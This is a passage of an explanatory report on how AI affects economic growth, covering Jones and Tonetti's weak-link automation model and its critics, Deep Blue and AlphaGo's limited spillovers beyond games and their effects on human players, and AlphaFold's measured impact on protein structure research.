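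The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost all TFP growth could have come from something other than automation. In a disclaimer in the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and they still plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

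They also need to assume that firms first automate the tasks on which human labour is most expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution improved human walking and eyesight over millions of years but did not select for skill at chess. The assumption fits calculators and chess engines very well. It is less obvious for farm machinery, which took over work that required more strength than thought, although that work certainly used a lot of labour.

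### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so output rises and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel, and the tasks that people still do slow it down.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 the average person is 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

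The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless there are essential tasks that people must always do. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is best read as the point where the model stops applying.

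What separates the two is a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + x/(1 − σ)) / yearly growth in total output

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5%, x at 1.7% and total output growing 3%, Φ comes out at about 1 (0.95 from the full set of parameters). With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2. Above 1, each round of ideas more than pays for the next and growth explodes. Below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. A lower σ brings Φ down, which is how weak links enter.

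The cautious simulation is surprisingly close to the line. At Φ = 0.95, the model's eventual growth rate is 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get near it. Jones and Tonetti also ran it in three variants. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people keep 3% of tasks for ever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5%, the rate at which people improve. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The variants have very different outcomes, but their paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so people could live through that whole period without being able to tell from growth figures which one they were in.

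These projections have changed over time. The only baseline in January had output 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. The computer-industry scenario was added later. It showed growth of just under 10% in 2040 in the March paper and 13% in Charles Jones's May slides, which called it "Moore's Law Everywhere". A later version of the paper, discussed on the blog Bayesian Investor, also has 13% but lowers σ to 0.2. The cautious scenario hardly changed and still has growth between 2% and 3% for decades.

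The two simulated futures differ because they assume different rates at which machines improve and spread across the economy, which the model cannot predict. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

### How good the evidence on σ is

Nobody can observe σ between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues survey this literature and find an average of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should all overstate σ between tasks, because when machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on old tasks and also give them new ones, and the studies count both responses as substitution.

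Computers provide a different kind of evidence. People use far more computing power than in the 1970s, and it is far cheaper. If σ were 1, these two changes would cancel and computers would keep a constant share of income, and if σ were higher, their share would grow. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%.

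The fall supports a σ below 1, but the earlier rise needs explaining, as does computing equipment's growing share of the capital stock between 1945 and 2000. In the task model, the share can rise with σ below 1 if computers take on new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling cost of the old ones. This is a reasonable account of the twentieth century, but it means we cannot infer σ from the share of income alone, because the share also depends on how many tasks computers have taken over. The decline since 2000 is still good evidence that σ is below 1, since people have surely not taken tasks back from computers.

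A harder problem is that economists estimate σ from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, while the formulas apply the same σ to a task that becomes unlimited. Given enough time and a strong enough reason, people might find substitutes for a slow task that they wouldn't bother with after a 10% change in price. A shop that cannot hire cashiers, for example, may redesign itself for self-checkout. If σ rises as tasks become more unbalanced, the formulas understate the gain, which the table shows climbing steeply once σ exceeds 0.5.

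### Whether the list of tasks is fixed

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, each of which people have always done in some form. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model treats these as new procedures for an old task. They acknowledge that repairing a computer is harder to fit in. When every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output, whereas in reality people take on new tasks because those tasks produce something worthwhile. Jones and Tonetti tried a richer version in which inventors create new products with their own tasks, but left it out because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

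Leaving out newer tasks could matter more for measuring past automation than the paper suggests. ChatGPT's list for the car industry includes only tasks that existed in 1950, so it leaves out later kinds of work, such as writing the software in a modern car. If people do most of the newer work, machines do less than 81% of today's tasks, and automation has been slower than the estimates suggest, in which case the 87% figure does not hold.

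New tasks also affect the value of a narrow tool, as they did when arithmetic became cheap. The 2% figure for unlimited software covers only what software does now, and leaves out things nobody would think to ask for until software was free.

### Whether general AI removes the slow tasks together

The weak-link argument is almost unavoidable for narrow systems, because a chess engine cannot start on the next task in the chain. Its critics are concerned with general AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that nothing in the model is particularly about AI and that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. Coey considers it a sensible account of past automation but unlikely to change an optimist's mind about the future.

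One of Coey's objections is that a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task in the model, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Jones and Tonetti could answer that firms have always had this incentive, because scarce tasks earn high returns, and that seventy years of data already include the resulting research. That reply is fair unless AI makes research much easier to direct than it was in the past. Coey expects AI to help scientists search more efficiently and recombine earlier work.

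Coey also suggests modeling AI separately, as a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. The model already includes digital workers, because it counts everything that is not a person as capital. But it has no way for them to multiply faster than other machines, or for progress in AI to speed up further progress in AI before it reaches the rest of the economy. The weak-link reply is that such a feedback loop mainly makes AI better at tasks it can already do, and those tasks account for a shrinking share of spending. To raise growth for long, the loop would have to enable AI to do new tasks.

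Another objection is that people and machines often do a task jointly. In the model, a better computer never makes anyone better at a human task, but a nurse with a good diagnostic program may get through the slow part of a shift more quickly. Jones and Tonetti could divide the nurse's work into smaller pieces and give some to the machine, much as they asked ChatGPT to break partly automated tasks into subtasks. This works when the pieces separate cleanly. If they do not, better machines speed up the bottleneck itself, and the model is too pessimistic. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

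The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because general-purpose robots will learn them all in the same way. It argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this change.

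This disagreement is more about when robots will be able to do ordinary physical work than about economics. The author thinks the model would produce the same high growth under these assumptions, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines do everything. On timing, Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But cars had to wait for software that could cope with the unexpected, so this one slow precedent does not refute the blog's claim that such software now exists and the remaining work is mostly hardware engineering.

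But σ would still matter. The blog's author expects weak links to persist after 2030, with energy in place of human labour, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. In an economy with unlimited robots but limited electricity, the two are still complements, and how much the robots can raise output depends on how well they can make do with less power.

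## Why superhuman chess and Go stayed inside the games

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, could not perform any of the slow tasks that hold an economy back, largely because its circuits were designed for chess.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the chips' designer, traces Deep Blue's method to a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The machine lists every legal move, every reply and every answer to each reply, down to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line, roughly by how many pawns ahead or behind it is. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

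Suppose the machine can play A or B. After A, the opponent's best reply leaves the game level, so A is worth 0. After B, the first reply the machine examines wins its queen, worth about nine pawns. B is therefore worth −9 at most, and the machine can skip all the other replies to B. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, and without pruning it could have needed up to 40 billion times as many to search equally far ahead.

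A typical search went 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. One workstation searched the first four moves, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. Thirty workstations searched the next four, which multiplied it by about a thousand again, and 480 special chips searched the last four. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second. Along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, the search could go about 40 moves deep.

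Each chip contained an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for every square, which Hsu describes as effectively a "silicon chessboard". A rook's square sent signals through empty squares until they reached the next piece, so the chip found all the attacks on the board at once. An ordinary processor needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position.

Speed was not enough to beat the best players. In 1984 David Levy, an international master, beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in much the same way in 1996. Hsu's team responded by adding more chess knowledge to the scoring function, including pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. If the king had not castled, the chip calculated how safe it would be on either side of the board and in the centre, then weighted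 the three scores partly by how easily it could castle. The team adjusted the weights by hand between games in 1997.

Little of Deep Blue was useful outside chess. Its chips could detect a pinned bishop but could not represent a share price or a molecule. The search method suits games in which two players take turns, and Hsu's suggestions for further work were a consumer chess chip and the Japanese game of shogi. He thought Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future. IBM's engineers learned how to divide a huge search among many processors, a skill they could use elsewhere, though its later effects are hard to trace. The workstations could do other jobs, and similar machines were already doing them before the match.

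### What IBM promised

According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team*, IBM supported Deep Blue to promote its image as a leader in computer technology and hoped the research would help with complex problems in business and science. Soon after the match, Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues listed data mining, weather forecasting, financial risk and molecular simulations for drug research as applications in *IndustryWeek*. Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* (1997) reported that the technology would cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about six.

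Drug development still usually takes ten years or more. IBM's own history of its chess computer, *Deep Blue*, says the machine's architecture was widely used in financial modelling and helped drug companies, but names no customer or drug.

Other announcements described real work done by different computers. IBM's *From Deep Blue to Deep Space* (1997) pointed out that the flight computer on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft used a version of the RS/6000 technology in Deep Blue's workstations. It also said that Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had ordered an IBM supercomputer of this family to simulate ageing nuclear warheads. Neither job needed a chess program. Bartholomew and colleagues note that similar systems were already running at more than 2,800 sites and that IBM had not developed the computer to defeat Kasparov. Business Standard reported that when Deep Blue was not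 playing chess, it processed player statistics for basketball coaches and data for the insurance market Lloyd's. Its sister machines probably did this work instead, since chess chips would not have helped.

Parallel computing spread through business and science, but it was already spreading in 1997, and the chess match served mainly as an advertisement for it.

IBM retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian and started new projects for other problems. In 1999 it set up a $29 million Deep Computing Institute to work on optimisation, simulation and pattern discovery (ESJ, *IBM's Deep Computing Institute Combines Best of Both Worlds*, 1999). The institute's first release was software for visualising data (Computerworld, *IBM opens research program releases source code*). In December 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a new parallel computer for protein folding (History of Information, *IBM's Blue Gene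 Project Begins*). It also promoted a machine near Zurich with 128 general-purpose processors for uses such as weather prediction (The Irish Times, *Beating a world chess master would be no challenge for new supercomputer*).

It was easier to use a general supercomputer for chess than to use chess hardware for other problems, such as protein folding, which Deep Blue's chips could not simulate. According to IBM, Veselin Topalov, the challenger for the world title in 2010, used a Blue Gene supercomputer to prepare for the match.

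### What a game provides

Chess and Go have too many lines of play for any person or computer to check them all. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives 400 possible continuations in chess after each player has moved once, and about 130,000 in Go. Yet machines can master both games much more easily than many jobs with far fewer options, because of the conditions under which people play them.

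In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka use airline executives as an example of people who compete through moves and countermoves but have few chances to practise. The table compares the executives' work with a board game.

| | Chess or Go | Setting an airline's fares |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A short rulebook fixes every legal move | Managers invent new moves, and governments change the rules |
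| Information | Both players see the whole board | Rivals hide their costs and plans |
| Result | The game ends with an undisputed score | Profit depends on many other things, and may take years to appear |
| Practice | A program can play itself millions of times for little more than the cost of computing | Every trial involves real passengers and may start a price war |

Fixed rules allowed Hsu to build the board into a chip and let the machine work out future positions without error. Each game also ends in an undisputed result, so a learning program can test whether a change made it better. Because practice games are easy to run, the program can repeat the test until small improvements add up.

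Full information is probably the least important of the four. Programs began to beat leading poker professionals in 2017, although the players' cards are hidden, because poker has exact rules, a clear score and unlimited practice hands. Unlimited practice with an agreed score is much harder to replace. A program that sets fares can train on a simulated market, but it learns to beat the simulation, so its skill carries over to the real market only as far as the simulation is accurate.

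These conditions also limit what we can infer from success at games. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) study chess to learn about business, but acknowledge that chess is better defined and less uncertain than most strategic decisions. When a machine beats the world champion, we learn that it can master a task with exact rules and free practice, but much less about how it would do at tasks without them, which include most paid work.

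### From AlphaGo to other problems

Few later AI systems built on Deep Blue's methods. Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* describes it as the peak of hand-written AI, which was soon overtaken by neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers in response to examples. Nobody had written a good scoring function for Go, so DeepMind trained networks to score positions.

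AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, then searched only the promising lines. It learned first from games between strong human players and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five games.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play, without human games. AlphaZero then applied the same learning program to chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play, and its engineers supplied the rules and a way to represent the pieces and moves. The learning method worked for all three games, but the network trained on Go could not play chess.

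AlphaGo's method spread quickly among games. DeepMind published the algorithm but not the program, and by February 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had used a similar algorithm in the public program Leela. In chess, AlphaZero beat the leading free engine, Stockfish, in laboratory tests. Krakowski and colleagues recount that an open version of AlphaZero's approach, Leela Chess Zero, appeared within months and won the engine championship in 2019. Stockfish added a neural network and regained the title in 2020.

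Engineers had to rebuild more of the system for each problem outside board games. DeepMind's MuZero learned for itself how its moves changed the game, so it could also play old video games, but it still needed a score and a new round of training for each one. For AlphaTensor (2022), researchers turned matrix multiplication into a one-player game in which each move cancels part of a block of numbers and finishing in fewer moves means a faster calculation. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaProof (2024) treated a mathematical proof as a game whose moves are steps in the language Lean, and Lean's checker determined whether they were valid. DeepMind first had to use a language model to translate a large collection of practice problems into Lean.

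Each time, people designed a new board, moves and scoring system, then trained the system again. That is much less work than designing a chip, and it has allowed the method to be used in parts of mathematics and computing where Hsu's chips could never have been. But the method succeeds where someone can turn the problem into a game with reliable scoring. Mathematicians can use a proof checker for this, while a hospital manager or a school inspector has nothing like it and might wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

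### What the machines did to the players

The effects inside the games were large, and chess and Go players record nearly everything they do, so researchers can measure them unusually well.

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached the Soviet Union only after 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this gap to compare how players in the two regions changed. The data cover more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary of the project. Western players improved when the machines arrived, and Soviet players later partly caught up.

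Soviet players gained access to chess computers after 1989, but they also gained the freedom to travel and play abroad, among other changes. In an earlier working paper with a larger sample, Gaessler and Piezunka reported a pattern that freer travel would not obviously produce, which makes the machines a more convincing explanation. Early chess computers were better practice opponents for someone playing white, and people's results improved more with white than with black. Only players weaker than the machines then on sale improved, and the gains were larger where tournaments were scarce and human opponents hard to find.

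The machines were imperfect teachers because they did not make the careless mistakes that tired people make. People who had access to them became worse at punishing such mistakes in human opponents. *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, an INSEAD Knowledge article on the research, therefore recommends practising with people as well.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman program, to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

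Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, a move that began a previously unrecorded sequence was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Copying explains part of this, since about 40% of the moves matched the program's first choice and players could have memorised some of them. But when Shin and colleagues removed the matching moves, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players seem to have learned some general lessons from the machines, although the study covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

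Choi and colleagues looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. They analysed 749,190 moves from 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019, and their main measure uses the first thirty moves of each game. Before the release, a professional's average move gave a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of 30.5%. The number of serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by at least ten points each, fell by 33.7%. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower.

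Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program released in 2015, was much weaker than the professionals and did not improve their play. This fits the finding that chess computers helped only the players they could beat.

Neither Go study has a comparison group of professionals who never had access to the programs. Choi and colleagues compare younger players with older ones, but the older players were learning from the programs too, so the difference between age groups understates the full effect. Both studies also judge human moves with the kind of program that players now study, which could reward imitation. I still trust the main result because these programs are the best judges available, since they beat all human players, and because no other event explains such a sudden improvement after decades of little change.

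Improving each of a player's fifteen opening moves by 0.756 percentage points would add about 11 points to their chance of winning if the opponent had not improved, but the opponents had the same software. Younger players gained only 2.4 percentage points in their chance of winning, and their older opponents lost the same amount. In an ordinary industry, a tool that cut serious errors by a third would give customers better products. In Go it produced better games, which some spectators enjoy, but the total number of victories stayed the same because each match has one winner.

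### When players may use the engine

Krakowski and colleagues examined what happens to human skill when chess players use machines. They followed 112 people who played in three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary tournaments, people played without a chess engine. In "centaur" tournaments, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments, the program chose every move, and the person only selected and adjusted the program.

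In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was about 183 points higher, one standard deviation in this sample, was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur and engine games, a player's rating made almost no difference. A stronger engine did not help much either, because everyone could get a good one cheaply or for free. Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

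Winning came to depend on a different human skill, that of choosing engines, tuning them and preparing for a particular opponent. Players who had done well in earlier centaur games were more likely to win later ones, by 7.6 percentage points for each standard deviation in their record. Skill at ordinary chess did not predict this ability in centaur games, and may have slightly reduced it in engine games.

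The results for engine games are shaky because there were only 122 of them and players of different strengths increasingly sorted themselves into different formats. The centaur result is more secure, since it rests on 905 games, and it also fits the weak-link argument. Once everyone had an engine, choosing good moves was no longer scarce, and winning depended on the small jobs around it. Those jobs changed who was good at chess but did not make chess a bigger activity.

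### Why people still play for money

Chess and Go still have professional players, even though a free program plays better than any of them. Tournaments forbid players to use engines during a match, and sponsors still pay. Choi and colleagues report that Japan's Kisei tournament awards its winner about $413,000 and that China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold more than ten major professional tournaments a year. In 2020, four years after AlphaGo's victory, the Korean player Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 in prizes, and a leading Japanese player won nearly $1.2 million.

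The audience pays to see a contest between people. Like the musicians in Baumol's string quartet, the players are part of the product. Even Deep Blue drew a crowd because a human champion had something to lose. IBM's press room held 90 people, but more than 300 journalists eventually got accreditation, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch. Engines now play far better chess in their own championships, but these have not replaced the human ones.

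There is no reliable figure for the whole chess or Go business, which includes lessons, clubs, books and websites as well as prizes, but we can estimate a generous upper limit for professional Go. If all 1,241 professionals in the study by Choi and colleagues had earned as much as that Japanese player in 2020, their combined income would have been about $1.5 billion, or less than 0.002% of world output. Even if machines had taken over every professional game, the effect would have been too small to notice in the growth figures.

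Few other jobs have this protection, because most customers are buying a result, such as a correctly read X-ray. Sport and live music have it, and perhaps so do some restaurants, where a good waiter's company is part of the evening. People may also insist on a human decision in courts and transplant wards, but there they want someone to be responsible for it. That demand could weaken if people came to trust the machines, or if the law made somebody else liable.

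Even within chess and Go, machines have replaced people where the customer wanted only a result. Chess players with computers entered fewer tournaments, some of which had mainly been practice against other people. Shin Jin-seo used to review finished games with other professionals to find mistakes, and said that the programs had made these discussions "almost meaningless". Accountants and translators are more like those practice partners than like a champion, because clients pay for correct accounts or a good translation and seldom mind who produced them.

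## What AlphaFold changed in protein science

Structural biologists, who determine the shapes of proteins by experiment, don't have audiences who keep them employed by wanting to watch people do the work, as chess champions do. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released several hundred thousand structures predicted by AlphaFold for free, and a year later it released predictions for nearly every known protein, more than 200 million. If free, accurate software was going to replace skilled scientists in any field, structural biology was a likely one.

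### Finding a structure in the laboratory

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain is usually several hundred amino acids long, and it folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do, largely by determining which other molecules it can bind. A protein's structure is the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms. Researchers used the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, to design the version of it used in the mRNA vaccines.

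A protein's shape is much harder to find than the order of its amino acids, which laboratories can easily infer from DNA. Mohnen and Gans (2026) describe the usual steps in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. A team copies the gene into a host cell, gets the cell to make the protein, and purifies it. In x-ray crystallography, the most common method, the team then grows a crystal of the protein, fires x-rays at it and records how they scatter. To work out where the atoms are, the team needs both the strength of the scattered waves and their phase, meaning how their peaks and troughs line up, but the detector measures only the strength.

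Determining a protein's structure by experiment takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, tried to make the process routine. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected led to a published structure, and each structure cost about $66,000 to $138,000. In an ordinary laboratory, a structure can take months or years and cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

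*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that since the 1970s researchers have deposited about 130,000 unique structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Biologists know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, so fewer than 0.1% of them have a structure determined by experiment.

For half a century, scientists also tried to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A computer cannot try every shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Testing ten trillion of them a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

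### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, the version behind the 2020 breakthrough, takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and a collection of similar sequences, mostly from other species. The similar sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may stop the protein from working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. A pair that has changed together in many species is therefore probably close together in the folded protein, even if far apart along the chain.

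AlphaFold can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one. A neural network combines this information and repeatedly refines its estimates of the distances and angles between amino acids until it has a complete structure. DeepMind first trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, so AlphaFold depends on decades of the slow experiments it seemed likely to replace. DeepMind then added some of the network's most confident predictions for proteins with unknown structures to the training data.

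Along with the predicted structure, AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 90, the amino acid's predicted position is usually reliable in detail. Between 70 and 90, the backbone of the chain is reliable but the side chains may not be. A stretch of the protein that scores below 50 often has no fixed shape. Proteins with few known relatives tend to score lower because AlphaFold has fewer related sequences to compare.

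Scientists could measure AlphaFold's accuracy unusually well because the field had held a blind contest, CASP, every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet released, and teams predict the structures. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions, and CASP's assessors treat a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experiment. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020.

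John Moult, who founded the contest, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher in the same field, agreed in the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, even though AlphaFold had made parts of the field's research programmes obsolete. He added that the verdict applied to single protein chains. Many proteins function while joined to other chains or to different molecules, and the contest's headline score gives little information about those arrangements.

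### Laboratories kept solving structures

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 to find out whether predictions had replaced experiments. They counted each batch of near-identical structures once and left out those from the Covid-19 virus. Deposits did not fall after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, and may have risen slightly.

Near the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, also kept publishing papers on experimental structures at about the same rate.

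AlphaFold did change how people solve structures. X-ray experiments don't record the phases needed to calculate a structure, so crystallographers often use molecular replacement, in which they take the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess and adjust it to fit their data. This usually works if the two proteins share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, someone had to have solved the similar protein's structure by experiment, but AlphaFold can supply a first guess for almost any protein.

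The use of molecular replacement rose most where suitable first guesses had been scarce. For x-ray structures with no known relative in the archive, it rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. It rose by 12 points for proteins whose closest relative shared up to a third of their sequence, and by five to seven points for the rest, where at least about 90% of teams already used it. By early 2024, among structures whose teams named their first guess, more than half of those without a close relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

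Even if AlphaFold made this work easier, the total hardly moved. One reason is that 87% of the structures in the sample already had a close relative in the archive, so the largest benefit went to about one structure in eight. Another is that molecular replacement comes after the team has made the protein, grown the crystal and collected the x-ray data, and AlphaFold did little to speed up these complementary tasks.

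### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures never solve one, and AlphaFold could have helped them more than it helped crystallographers. Hill and Stein tested this with 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the papers that add to knowledge about it. About 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release, so its predictions added little for them. For the other 92%, the unsolved proteins, the prediction was often the first good structure available. If a lack of structures had been limiting research, papers on unsolved proteins should have become more common relative to papers on solved ones.

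Between 2017 and 2020, solved proteins had an average of 4.8 linked papers each, not counting papers that reported structures, while unsolved proteins had 0.55. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers. Before AlphaFold, research on the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024, the relative rise had reached 35% to 40%.

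This rise is relative, since the number of papers in the database fell for both groups. The estimates imply that after 2021, papers per solved protein fell by about 39% and papers per unsolved protein by about 23% to 29%. Dividing the share that remained for unsolved proteins by the share that remained for solved ones gives the 16% to 25% rise. Much of the fall is probably a delay in record-keeping, since curators take time to link new papers. The comparison can therefore show that attention moved towards unsolved proteins, but not whether biologists did more research in total. It also assumes that the delay is similar for both groups. If curators caught up faster on unsolved proteins, the relative rise would look larger than it was.

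Hill and Stein's averages imply that unsolved proteins received about 44% of this research before AlphaFold, if each paper counts once. A relative rise of 22% would bring that share to about 49%. That is a noticeable shift for a large field in three years, but most biologists must have kept studying the same proteins.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation shows what the new structures made possible. Her laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer to fuse with sperm, but not how Bouncer recognised a sperm cell. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had linked to reproduction and whose structure nobody had solved. The team could then propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. They had to test this idea with further experiments before publishing it in 2024.

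We are less certain how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited its main papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did, as we would expect if the predictions were responsible. But only about 2% of all the papers cited them. If the relative rise consists of extra papers, between 14% and 20% of the research on unsolved proteins would not otherwise have happened, which is several times the share that cites AlphaFold. Either most researchers who benefited did not cite it, or something else caused part of the shift. Researchers fail to cite free databases often enough that the first explanation is plausible, though the gap is large.

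Two other checks support this finding. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distantly related protein had a known structure, the relative rise shrank to between 7% and 17%. They also compared short proteins just above and below the 15-amino-acid minimum for AlphaFold's database. Research grew much faster on those with predictions, but the sample was so small that the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase. They found no matching rise in early drug research.

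### Why users gained more than the field

A different study seems to show a much larger effect on experiments. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, used data on 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures to compare researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold 2 users submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. But they published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories published 5.1% more, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Google DeepMind supported the work, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

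Arithmetic explains some of the difference from Hill and Stein. Papers citing AlphaFold account for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024, according to Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. If AlphaFold raised these users' output by 47%, then without it, for every 100 structures the field produced, they would have produced about 14 instead of 20.5, and the field's total would have been 93.5. AlphaFold would therefore have raised the total by only 7%, and by less in earlier years, when fewer people used it. Quarterly deposits vary enough to hide a rise of that size.

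AlphaFold users may also have been more productive for other reasons. If one laboratory deposits 15 structures a year and another deposits 10, and only the first adopts AlphaFold, users will appear 50% more productive than non-users even if neither laboratory's output changes. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study in which Yu found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

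Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to remove this bias by matching users with researchers who had similar records beforehand, but matching can miss differences in resources. A laboratory that has just won a large grant may hire more staff, buy a better microscope and start using AlphaFold in the same year, and its output would have grown anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that such differences could explain part of the result and that they cannot establish cause and effect.

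The study treats citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, which probably overstates how much people rely on it from day to day. It also separates researchers who cited AlphaFold as part of their methods from those who cited it only as background, and the two groups had mostly similar gains in papers and citations. If AlphaFold were responsible for the gains, the researchers who used it in their methods should have gained more. It seems more likely that ambitious researchers both keep up with new methods and publish slightly more. Users of other recent advances in structural biology mostly had increases in papers of about the same size.

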